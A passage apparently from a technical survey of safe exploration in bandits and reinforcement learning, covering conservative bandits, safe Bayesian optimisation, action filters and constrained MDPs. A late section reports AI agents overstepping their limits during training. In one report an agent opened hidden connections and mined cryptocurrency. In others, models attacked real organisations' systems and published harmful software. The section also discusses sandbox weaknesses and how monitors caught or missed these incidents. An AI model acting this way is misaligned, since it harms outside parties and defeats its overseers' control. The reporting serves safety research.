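$$\sqrt{TKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where L grows only logarithmically with T. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second pays for the rounds spent following a baseline that isn't the best action, and it doubles when α is halved. Wu and colleagues prove that a penalty of order K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the condition has to hold only in the last round. A cruder method, which builds the whole budget first and then runs UCB, can multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example.

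*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to contextual bandits, where the baseline's reward may vary with the context. Its algorithm takes the optimistic action only if the condition would hold for every set of reward weights consistent with the data. The extra regret from this caution stays below a constant however long the run lasts. In simulations with 100 actions, ordinary linear UCB broke the condition in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small, while the conservative version never did.

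Unlike a gate, this method doesn't need a list of critical contexts. It can even work when the system has only a forecast of the context. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of recommending seed to a farmer before anyone knows the season's weather.

### Why the early algorithms were too cautious

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compared Conservative UCB with a hypothetical version that knows its true budget. That version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, so most of Conservative UCB's extra regret in that test came from underestimating the budget, and very little from the conservative condition itself.

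They made two changes. Their algorithm adds up the rewards it received and subtracts a single margin for luck, instead of valuing each past choice at its lower bound. When the most promising action is too risky for the current budget, the algorithm also looks for another that passes the check before falling back on the baseline. That other action may earn more than the baseline, and the algorithm learns something from it either way.

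Garcelon and colleagues tested this on 70 simulated problems with ten actions each, with α = 0.05 and the fourth-best action as the baseline. Even on the problem where their method had the smallest advantage, it reduced regret by more than 51%. Using only the new budget estimate reduced it by 43%, and using only the new way of choosing actions reduced it by 12%.

They also relax the condition so that it has to hold only at regular checkpoints, since a manager may look at the figures only every few days. The system can then fall short early and make up the shortfall by playing the baseline before the next checkpoint. With μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and a checkpoint at round 1,000, it could earn nothing in the first 100 rounds and still meet the condition by following the baseline for the other 900.

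### Spending the budget in the wrong place

Suppose the system follows the baseline for 1,000 quiet rounds and builds up an allowance of 50. That is enough for 111 trials that each lose 0.5, because each trial round also adds 0.05 to the allowance. If the next 100 rounds are all critical, the system can fail in every one without breaking the condition.

The algorithm may even explore more in the critical rounds. Rare contexts produce unfamiliar combinations of features, and linear UCB gives these a large bonus. By the time such a context arrives, the algorithm may have built up plenty of exploration budget during the quiet rounds.

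*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) recommends conservative bandits for health care and investment, where losses below the baseline are hard to tolerate. The cumulative condition suits investment better, because an investor can offset a bad day with profits from earlier days, but a patient harmed by a treatment gains nothing from previous patients' good results.

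A designer could try to solve this by including the harm in the reward. Suppose the worst outcome is a reward of 0 in ordinary contexts and −1,000 in critical ones. The system would then need about 20,000 baseline rounds before it could first try an unknown action in a critical context, while ordinary exploration could start as early as before. This works much like a gate, and it requires the same knowledge of which contexts are critical. But after those rounds, the condition permits a loss of 1,000 in a single round.

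A gate has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit the total loss. Under the 2012 rule, the system chose about half of its holiday recommendations at random. If the usual documents earn 0.5 and random ones earn 0.1, exploring at a rate of 0.49 reduces the average reward to about 0.30. That is a 39% loss relative to the baseline, far more than Zonlex's manager would accept.

An algorithm can combine the two by using a cumulative budget in ordinary contexts and a stricter rule in critical ones. The table shows what several rules would allow in 100 critical rounds after 1,000 quiet ones, again with μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. A complete failure is an action with an average reward of 0.

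| Rule in critical contexts | Complete failures allowed | Largest total loss against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share one budget with ordinary contexts | 100 | 50 |
| Keep a separate budget | 10 | 5 |
| Earn at least 90% of the baseline in every round | 0 | 5 |
| Always follow the baseline | 0 | 0 |

A separate budget and a per-round limit allow the same total loss but distribute it differently. Under the separate budget, ten people could bear all of it, while the per-round limit spreads it thinly over 100. The separate budget is probably good enough when the harm is seeing irrelevant documents, but the per-round limit is much better for drug doses.

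Always following the baseline is also safer than the 2012 rule, provided the baseline is reliable in critical contexts. The 2012 rule exploits the system's own estimates in those contexts, even if the estimates are poor. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in reinforcement learning, following the baseline may not replenish the budget immediately.

### Limits that hold in every round

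*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires the expected reward of every action to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. Its motivating examples are clinical trials, where an experiment shouldn't harm any individual patient, and recommender systems, where a very bad recommendation would make a user lose faith in the service.

This seems to leave no way to start learning, since an unfamiliar action can't be shown to meet the limit. Their solution is to mix a small random step into the baseline action:

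$$x=(1-\rho)\,x_{\text{baseline}}+\rho\,\zeta,$$

where x is a list of numbers describing the action, ζ is a random direction, and ρ is small enough that even the worst direction is acceptable. In one simulation, the baseline earns 0.5 and every action must earn at least 0.4. Their formula allows ρ to be about 0.07, and the early actions earned about 0.475 on average. These small variations gradually reveal how each feature affects the reward. Once the system has enough data, it chooses among all actions whose pessimistic estimates pass the limit. The number of rounds that rely on the baseline grows only like log T, compared with a bound of √T for an earlier method.

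A system can change a dose or a price in small steps, but a recommender must show either the baseline's document or a different one. It could show the different document with a probability of 7%, but this gives weaker protection. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) distinguishes limits that each chosen action must meet from limits that only the average over the system's random choices must meet. Suppose the system follows a baseline worth 0.5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes an action worth 0. The average is 0.45, so an exploration rate of 0.1 satisfies the second kind of limit in every round, even though one person in ten gets the worst action.

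Even the stronger limit applies to an action's average reward, not to each outcome, so a treatment that helps most patients but kills a few could satisfy it. Measuring safety separately from reward is therefore often better.

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, do this for linear bandits. After each action, the system observes a noisy reward and a noisy measure of safety. They count only violations of the safety limit, so a very safe round can't pay for an unsafe one. Their algorithm for strict safety starts from an action already known to be safe:

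1. Estimate how the features affect reward and safety, then add random noise to the estimates to encourage exploration.
2. Find the action that looks best under the noisy estimates.
3. Move from that action back towards the known safe one until even a pessimistic estimate meets the limit.

For example, suppose the algorithm proposes a dose of 30 mg, 10 mg is known to be safe, and side effects must not exceed 0.4 on some scale. If the pessimistic estimate of side effects is 0.02 per milligram, the algorithm lowers the dose to 20 mg.

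With high probability, the algorithm never violates the limit. Its regret is at most of order

$$\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\Gamma}\right)\sqrt{d^{3}T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, Δ is how much less the known safe action earns than the best safe one, and Γ is how far the known safe action is from the limit. With Δ = 0.5 and Γ = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 6. With Γ = 0.01, it is 51. A barely safe starting point therefore makes learning much more expensive, because there is so little room to try anything else.

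Without a known safe action, no algorithm can guarantee zero violations. Gangrade and Saligrama's method for that case keeps total violations to about √(d³T). Under that bound, going from 10,000 rounds to a million could increase total violations tenfold, though the average per round would fall to a tenth. That may be acceptable if each violation is a mild annoyance, but not if it is an overdose.

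*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the per-round rule to networks of systems that learn together, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it to related tasks that share learned information.

### Expanding a safe set

Rewards and risks are often not linear. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, handles curved relationships as long as they are smooth. It belongs to Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that search for the best setting of a system with a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings have similar results. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) describes a version of the procedure:

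1. Start with at least one setting known to be safe.
2. Certify every setting whose pessimistic safety estimate passes the limit.
3. Among the certified settings, find those that might be the best and those that might allow the system to certify new ones.
4. Try whichever of these has the most uncertain result, update the model and repeat.

The simplest smoothness assumption is the one Khan and colleagues make, applied here to safety. It limits how much the safety score can change per unit of distance to at most L, the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a robot arm needs a safety score of at least 0.5, its score at speed 10 is at least 0.8, and L is 0.1. The score can't fall below 0.5 within 3 units, so every speed from 7 to 13 is safe. If the system then tries speed 13 and finds a score of at least 0.7, it can certify speeds up to 15. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses similar reasoning to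 extend a robot's known safe area to the surrounding area.

The guarantee depends on L. If the designer sets L to 0.05 when it is really 0.1, the system certifies speed 16 at the start, where the true score could be as low as 0.2. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions reports of safety violations caused by badly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. A later variant, LoSBO, instead relies on a known upper limit for L. This limit is easier to interpret, but someone still has to know it. Setting it very high is safe but slows the search, because each trial then certifies only a few neighbors.

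SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe gap. Suppose the arm shakes dangerously at speeds from 16 to 18 but works best at 22. A system that starts at 10 will never reach 22, because every step on the way has to be safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that with a poor starting set and cautious settings, the search may never leave that set, so it would find only the best option within it. Newer methods still need a safe start. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), for instance, proves that each trial is safe if someone supplies one.

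In a critical context, a system could use SafeOpt to explore only among certified actions instead of stopping exploration entirely. This would suit speeds, doses and temperatures, where distance has a natural meaning. It would be harder with documents, because two price lists may differ by a single digit and showing a client the wrong one could still ruin a negotiation.

### Random actions that pass a safety rule

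If people can state in advance what makes an action dangerous, ε-greedy needs only a small change. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) describes an agent that checks actions against rules such as "if a car is close and directly above, don't move up". With probability ε, the agent chooses at random among the actions that pass, or among all actions if none passes. This version, guided exploration, does not check greedy choices. A second version, full guidance, also checks the greedy choice and, if it breaks a rule, replaces it with a random action that passes.

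They tested both on five games, with a deep Q-network as the learning system. The table shows each agent's highest reward over 25,000 attempts.

| Game | Ordinary ε-greedy | Guided exploration | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

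The rules improved the best reward in every game and reduced deaths or collisions during training. Nikonova and colleagues deliberately chose games where an agent has to stay safe to score well, so the rules might reduce rewards in a task where the best strategy involves some risk.

In Crossroad, an agent given a penalty for collisions instead of a rule did no better than the ordinary agent, and it had to collide with cars to learn from the penalty. In another test, a simple classifier learned to recognize unsafe situations and worked almost as well as the handwritten rules. Like the fear model, though, it may need examples of accidents before it can prevent any.

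A filter, like leaving action C out of the random draw in the earlier example, allows more exploration than a gate. However, the designer must know which actions are dangerous to use a filter, while a gate requires only a judgment about the context.

The method offers the least protection when no action passes, because it then draws from all of them, including the worst. Falling back on a trusted baseline or stopping to ask for help would be more sensible where possible. The method also didn't eliminate deaths, and in some games the reduction was fairly small. Nikonova and colleagues attribute this to rules that cover only one step ahead. In Ms. Pac-Man, a move can satisfy every rule and still lead into a corridor where the ghosts will trap the player a few steps later.

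## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

Bandit theory leaves out traps like the corridor in Ms. Pac-Man, because in a bandit the next context doesn't depend on the action the system just chose. A robot's or car's actions do affect the situations it faces next, so a trial that is harmless in itself can take it somewhere it can't get back from.

Reinforcement learning describes such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes

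$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

### Braking too late

Suppose a car learns to drive near a cliff. It explores freely until it is 10 meters from the edge, where a gate stops all exploration and the car brakes as hard as it can. At 20 meters per second, with a maximum deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop. Even though the gate works as designed, the car goes over the edge at about 15 meters per second.

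The designer could include speed in the state and close the gate when the remaining distance equals the braking distance. That is one action too late, because a random action can leave the car unable to stop in time. If an action lasts a second and full acceleration is 3 meters per second squared, a car starting at 20 meters per second covers 21.5 meters during the action and then needs another 33 meters to stop from 23 meters per second. The gate therefore has to close about 55 meters from the edge. On ice the distance would be several times longer, and the car may not detect the ice. Lipton and colleagues' fear model also warned too late when its warnings covered only the last few moves before a fall.

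### The problem and its proposed remedies

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems. In the real world, a bad choice of action can destroy an agent or trap it permanently. Random exploration ignores this danger, and so do methods that assume untried actions will turn out well. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent following one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than an agent acting at random. For example, a driver who accelerates at random for one second may well recover, but a driver who holds full throttle to learn what happens may not regain control.

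They also point out that avoiding the worst outcomes can take very little knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about them, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer. Engineers often supply such knowledge as a fixed override, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

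Amodei and colleagues describe six more general remedies:

- Judge the agent by a measure that penalizes risk as well as rewarding success.
- Start from demonstrations by an expert, so that less exploration is necessary.
- Explore in a simulator.
- Explore only where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm.
- Allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. A dive is fine if the aircraft can still pull out in time.
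- Check risky actions with a human.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides methods into those that change what the agent tries to maximize and those that change how it explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Of the remedies listed, only the first changes what the agent tries to maximize. Bouneffouf's rules change how it explores, using an expert's list as outside knowledge and R-UCB's score as a measure of risk.

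Changing an agent's goal to penalize risk may do little to protect anyone while the agent is learning. Suppose one action always earns 1, and another earns 1.5 in 99% of trials and loses 20 in the other 1%. The second action has a higher average, 1.285, but its variance is about 4.6. An agent that subtracts a tenth of the variance values the second action at 0.83 and prefers the first. This preference is sensible once the agent knows about the rare loss, but the agent may have to incur the loss to learn about it.

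### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by whether the agent can return. Learners are usually assumed to be able to recover from any error. In an MDP, this assumption is called ergodicity, and it means that the agent can get from any state to any other. A crashed helicopter can't fly back to where it started, so its environment isn't ergodic, and guarantees that depend on ergodicity don't apply to it.

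Their agent has a home state, s₀, and someone may recall it at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the return policy gets the agent from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0\big)\ge\delta .$$

The probability accounts for the recall time, chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. A δ of 1 is usually unattainable because some unlucky sequence of events could break almost any machine.

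The definition applies to policies because no list of safe states would be enough. In one of their examples, two plans begin with the same action in the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state the agent can't leave. A gate that uses only the current state can't distinguish these plans.

It is also important to have a single return policy that works despite the uncertainty. Suppose the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another. A way back exists in both, but an agent that can't tell which world it is in doesn't know which way to go.

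Averaging over the possible worlds also overstates safety. In one grid world, a square of unknown height lies on the only way back, and one of its five possible heights would block the agent. The true chance of returning is therefore 0.8. A model that averages over the heights treats every attempt as having an independent 80% chance of success, so an agent that can keep trying seems certain to return. But the height doesn't change between attempts, so if the square blocks the agent once, it will block every later attempt.

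Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They keep the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain about a transition. The method has two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the best penalized chance of getting home, and record that chance for every state.
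2. Find the exploration policy that learns and earns the most, subject to an average penalized chance of return of at least δ at the time of recall.

The agent takes one action, updates its beliefs and plans again. In the example with the unknown square, the penalty reduces the chance of returning from 1 to 0.6. The method thus overstates the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two, which makes the agent more cautious.

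The grid worlds consist of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the neighboring squares. An ordinary explorer heads for unseen squares, drops into a pit and cannot climb out. In randomly generated worlds, agents with the safety constraint explored a larger share of the map than agents without it.

Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover exploring a two-square-kilometer area of Mars for 15,000 steps, using height data from an orbiting camera. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured learning by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell.

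| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

Without a constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint of 0.98 that used the average model without the penalty did just as badly. As in Karino and colleagues' cliff maze, some caution increased learning, because a stranded rover learns almost nothing more. Among the cautious rovers, there was still the usual trade-off between safety and learning. The one that learned most was allowed up to a 30% chance of being unable to return, a risk few operators would accept for their only rover.

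The algorithm as printed also resets "home" to the agent's current position each time it plans. The guarantee therefore applies to each plan separately, and the risk can accumulate over a long run. If each of 50 plans carried the maximum 2% risk, the chance of at least one permanent mistake would be 64%.

### Budgets for harm and filters on actions

Being able to return isn't always enough. A delivery robot can hit a pedestrian and still get back to its depot. Many researchers therefore use constrained MDPs, which add a cost c(s, a) for harm and a budget d. The agent maximizes its expected reward subject to

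$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Since costs are separate from rewards, an agent can't make up for a collision by delivering faster, as it could under a conservative bandit's single total. But the budget limits only the average cost per attempt. If a crash has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one attempt out of a hundred meets the limit (ignoring the discount), even though it would crash about ten times over 1,000 training attempts.

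Standard algorithms for constrained MDPs often meet the budget only after they finish learning. A designer can keep them within it during learning by adding an action filter, or shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is too dangerous. Nikonova and colleagues' rules were a simple filter that checked one step ahead. A better filter also checks whether a safe continuation would still exist after the action.

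The car is traveling at 20 meters per second, 50 meters from the cliff. If it coasts for a second, it has 30 meters left and needs 25 to stop. Accelerating for that second instead would leave 28.5 meters, but the car would then need 33 to stop. The filter allows coasting and blocks accelerating, while a gate would have to allow both or forbid both.

### Three methods from 2026

A filter needs something safe to fall back on. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) starts from a reliable but mediocre policy and improves it cautiously, on tasks that include parking a car and hovering a helicopter. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an algorithm, SOOPER, with guarantees for the whole learning process.

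SOOPER falls back on a prior policy learned from a simulator or old data. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. The agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 5, but an estimate of 7 triggers the prior policy. The algorithm raises the estimate wherever the agent's model is uncertain, so unfamiliar states count more against the budget.

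The agent also has to learn to act without the fallback. It trains in its own learned model, where an attempt ends as soon as the filter would intervene and earns only the reward expected from following the prior policy from that point. This encourages the agent to find routes that are both safe and more rewarding.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They assume known limits on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and that the prior policy is at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state. A driving policy that is safe on its usual route but cannot recover from a skid would not meet the second assumption.

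In five simulated tasks, where the agent had practiced under slightly wrong physics, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. SOOPER also drove a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy and stayed within the cost limit. SOOPER modeled the car's dynamics with a set of neural networks and used their disagreement as the margin of error. The proof requires the true dynamics to lie within that margin, which is hard to verify for neural networks, so the car runs are evidence that the method can work but don't demonstrate the guarantee.

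Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the surcharge with a set of sampled models. Each sample is one way the world might work, and a policy is acceptable only if its expected cost stays below a slightly reduced budget in every sample. If at least one sample is close enough to reality, the policy is safe in reality too. If each sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being close enough, the agent needs about 3,000 samples to be 95% sure of having a good one. Vignola and colleagues found far fewer were enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover the smaller number.

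Their agent maximizes reward under its best estimate of the dynamics, but its route must pass through enough uncertain territory to be informative. It therefore gives up estimated reward to explore only when the most rewarding route is not informative enough. When no safe route is informative enough, it stops exploring. The final policy is provably close to the best one the agent could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. As with SafeOpt, a better policy may lie across an unsafe gap.

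In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the agent never exceeded the limit, but a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. On a real race car, checking only the average also led to higher penalties during training. Moldovan and Abbeel's warning about average models still applies to far more powerful models.

Both guarantees concern expected costs. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, offer a stricter guarantee for a simpler setting. With high probability, their agent never enters an unsafe state. There are finitely many states, and the agent knows where every action leads but must discover which states are safe. It starts from states known to be safe and, like SafeOpt, assumes a known limit on how fast safety can change with distance. It enters a new state only if the state's pessimistic safety estimate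 passes, it can get there from its current safe area, and it can get back through states that have also passed. For example, it won't drop down to a ledge that is safe to stand on if it can't climb back up.

They tested it on a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain, treating slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the map. The agent had no violations and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe state once. The new method needs less computation but is more cautious, so it takes more steps to expand its safe area.

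| | Needed at the start | What stays safe, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | A prior policy that is safe from every state | Expected cost in each episode |
| Vignola and colleagues | A model good enough to certify at least one safe policy | Expected cost in each episode |
| Murali and colleagues | Some safe states and full knowledge of where actions lead | Every state the agent enters |

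The race-car methods also assume that someone puts the car back at the start after each attempt. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) instead learn whether a reset will be possible. Their method tries a new way of controlling a system only if pessimistic estimates show that the system will probably stay safe and end where it can be reset. A drone can usually return to its starting point during training, but a batch of chemicals may be resettable only in the early stages, before irreversible reactions begin.

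### Why no agent can safely try everything

All these methods need some initial knowledge of what is safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that it is dangerous for an agent without this knowledge to try to eventually learn to act well in any environment, even by exploring carefully.

They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that

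$$V^{*}_{t}-V^{\pi}_{t}\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Here V* is the highest expected future reward available from the agent's position at time t, and V^π is the expected future reward under the agent's own policy. The standard is lower than it looks because it ignores past losses. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet the standard by earning as much reward as the trap allows.

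The result has two main premises. The first is that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time or never return to the same state. The second, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to near-perfect rewards forever.

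The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps coming to the edge of a cliff, has jumped five times and never jumps again.
2. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the sixth jump brings perfect rewards forever.
3. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too. If it never jumps again, it would miss the perfect rewards there and break the guarantee.
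4. So it has to jump again. The same reasoning applies to the seventh jump and every later one, and to any other plan that a computer could carry out.
5. If each jump has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving shrinks to zero. With a chance of one in a thousand, it survives 1,000 jumps with probability 37% and 10,000 jumps with probability 0.005%.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. For an agent acting in the real world, Cohen and colleagues count that loss as incapacitation, since almost anyone with normal abilities could find a way to harm themselves. They conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

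One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test such a possibility.

The theorem applies only to agents with this very broad guarantee, and it describes what happens in the limit but not how soon. Ordinary ε-greedy isn't asymptotically optimal in this sense, since it can miss events that occur too rarely. Wendl and colleagues can prove both safety and good long-run performance because they consider a much narrower class of environments and start with a safe policy.

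An agent that weighs the risks may reasonably stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a familiar action always earns 1/2, and another earns 0 unless it has switched on, after which it earns 1 forever. The agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. At the start, it assigns a probability of 1/4 to the second action already being on, so one trial is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.59, more than the 0.5 from the familiar action. If a trial at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will ever switch on falls to about 1%, and another trial is worth at most 0.46. The agent then does better to stop, even though the action may still switch on and earn 1 forever.

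If a strict gate always prevents a system from exploring in a critical context that keeps recurring, the system can't be asymptotically optimal in Cohen and colleagues' sense. The risk of a fatal mistake is a good reason to give up that guarantee and keep the gate. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor.

### The simulator as a gate

A simulator or sandbox is the coarsest gate. The agent explores freely inside it, where nothing is at stake, and doesn't explore outside. Nobody has to rate contexts by risk or choose a similarity threshold. In the theorem's terms, the designer has prevented the agent's destruction without removing anything it needs for its task. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program is hardly incapacitated by being unable to destroy itself.

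Lessons from simulation, like those from low-stakes contexts, have to apply in the real high-stakes setting. A car trained only on simulated dry roads will have learned the wrong braking distance for ice. Amodei and colleagues expect that some real exploration will always be necessary, and suggest learning about the dangers in simulation, then exploring more conservatively in reality. SOOPER's race car did roughly that, using a prior policy from a simulator and a filter on the real track.

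Sandboxes have become standard for AI agents that use computers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, treats it as a fixed rule that a web agent able to take real actions must train on a copy or mock version of the site, because exploration includes actions nobody anticipated. The agent then moves through several stages and reaches a live system only in the last, where a human must confirm risky actions. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for all such training. An agent can save a snapshot of a sandbox's disk and restore it later, so mistakes inside the sandbox can be undone.

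A gate that allows exploration only in a sandbox works only if the sandbox contains the agent's mistakes. *The Missing Half* (2026) points out that an agent inside a sandbox can disrupt training by using up memory or filling the disk, and that the risk to outside files and networks depends on how strictly the sandbox is configured.

### Agents that got out

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes a failure of this kind at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers where ROME was training. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several training runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

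According to the logs, the agent started these actions itself. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for either, and the assigned tasks didn't require them. The matching times and logs are strong evidence that the agent was responsible, but they don't explain why it acted this way. The report calls the actions side effects of using tools under reinforcement learning. The problem wasn't visible in the training curves, so the team learned of it only because a separate system was monitoring the traffic.

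In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In the most serious case, a model published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When the researchers reran parts of that episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model more often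 acknowledged that it might do harm, but its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model, shown single pieces of evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognize the evidence as real.

In one of the other cases, the model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, although in most reruns it carried on. In another, the model knew it was attacking a real company and assumed it had permission. When Anthropic recreated the most serious case in an actual simulation, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. It believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

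An agent that acts more freely because it believes it is in a simulation is applying its own context gate. By the earlier threshold formula, if real harm would outweigh the value of continuing by 99 to 1, the agent should stop unless it is more than 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated. These agents had a task to finish, which seems to have biased them toward believing that their surroundings were simulated. Disconnecting the network is much safer than relying on an agent to judge whether it is connected.

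ROME and the agents behind the break-ins were doing what they judged best for the task, not exploring at random in the ε-greedy sense, so setting ε to zero wouldn't have stopped them. A uniform random choice among ten actions would produce a particular 20-step sequence about once in 10²⁰ attempts, yet the agents in Anthropic's tests worked coherently for 10 to 34 hours. Both cases are closer to the coherent but badly chosen plans that Amodei and colleagues considered more worrying than random actions.

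A filter on actions could have helped, depending on what it checked. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, new ones that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. Others, which review an agent's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, as the agent had.

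## Abstaining or asking for help

When a gate stops exploration in a critical context, the system takes the action it estimates is best, but that estimate may rest on very little data. Suppose the system has tried an action three times in such contexts, with a good result each time. An action that fails disastrously in one trial out of ten would produce that record 73% of the time. With ε at 0, the system now takes this action in every critical round. Doing nothing, or asking someone who knows the right action, would be better.

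### Committing or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut study a contextual bandit with two actions. The system can commit, which means following a policy it has already learned, or abstain, which means doing nothing and always gives a reward of 0. Committing can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit. When the system abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

A context x is a list of n numbers. The origin, where all the numbers are 0, represents a completely familiar context, and committing there earns something positive. The distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar a context is. The reward for committing, r(x), satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast it can change:

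$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If L = 2 and committing earns 0.5 at the origin, it could lose up to 5.5 at a distance of 3 and almost 2,000 at a distance of 1,000. The condition therefore limits losses near familiar contexts but lets them keep growing further away.

### Two negative results

Liaw and Plaut first prove that exploring without regard to familiarity can be ruinous. Suppose committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, and contexts arrive at random with an infinite average distance from the origin. An algorithm that always commits in the first round then has an expected regret of at least

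$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,0-(1-L\|x\|)\,]=L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|-1=\infty.$$

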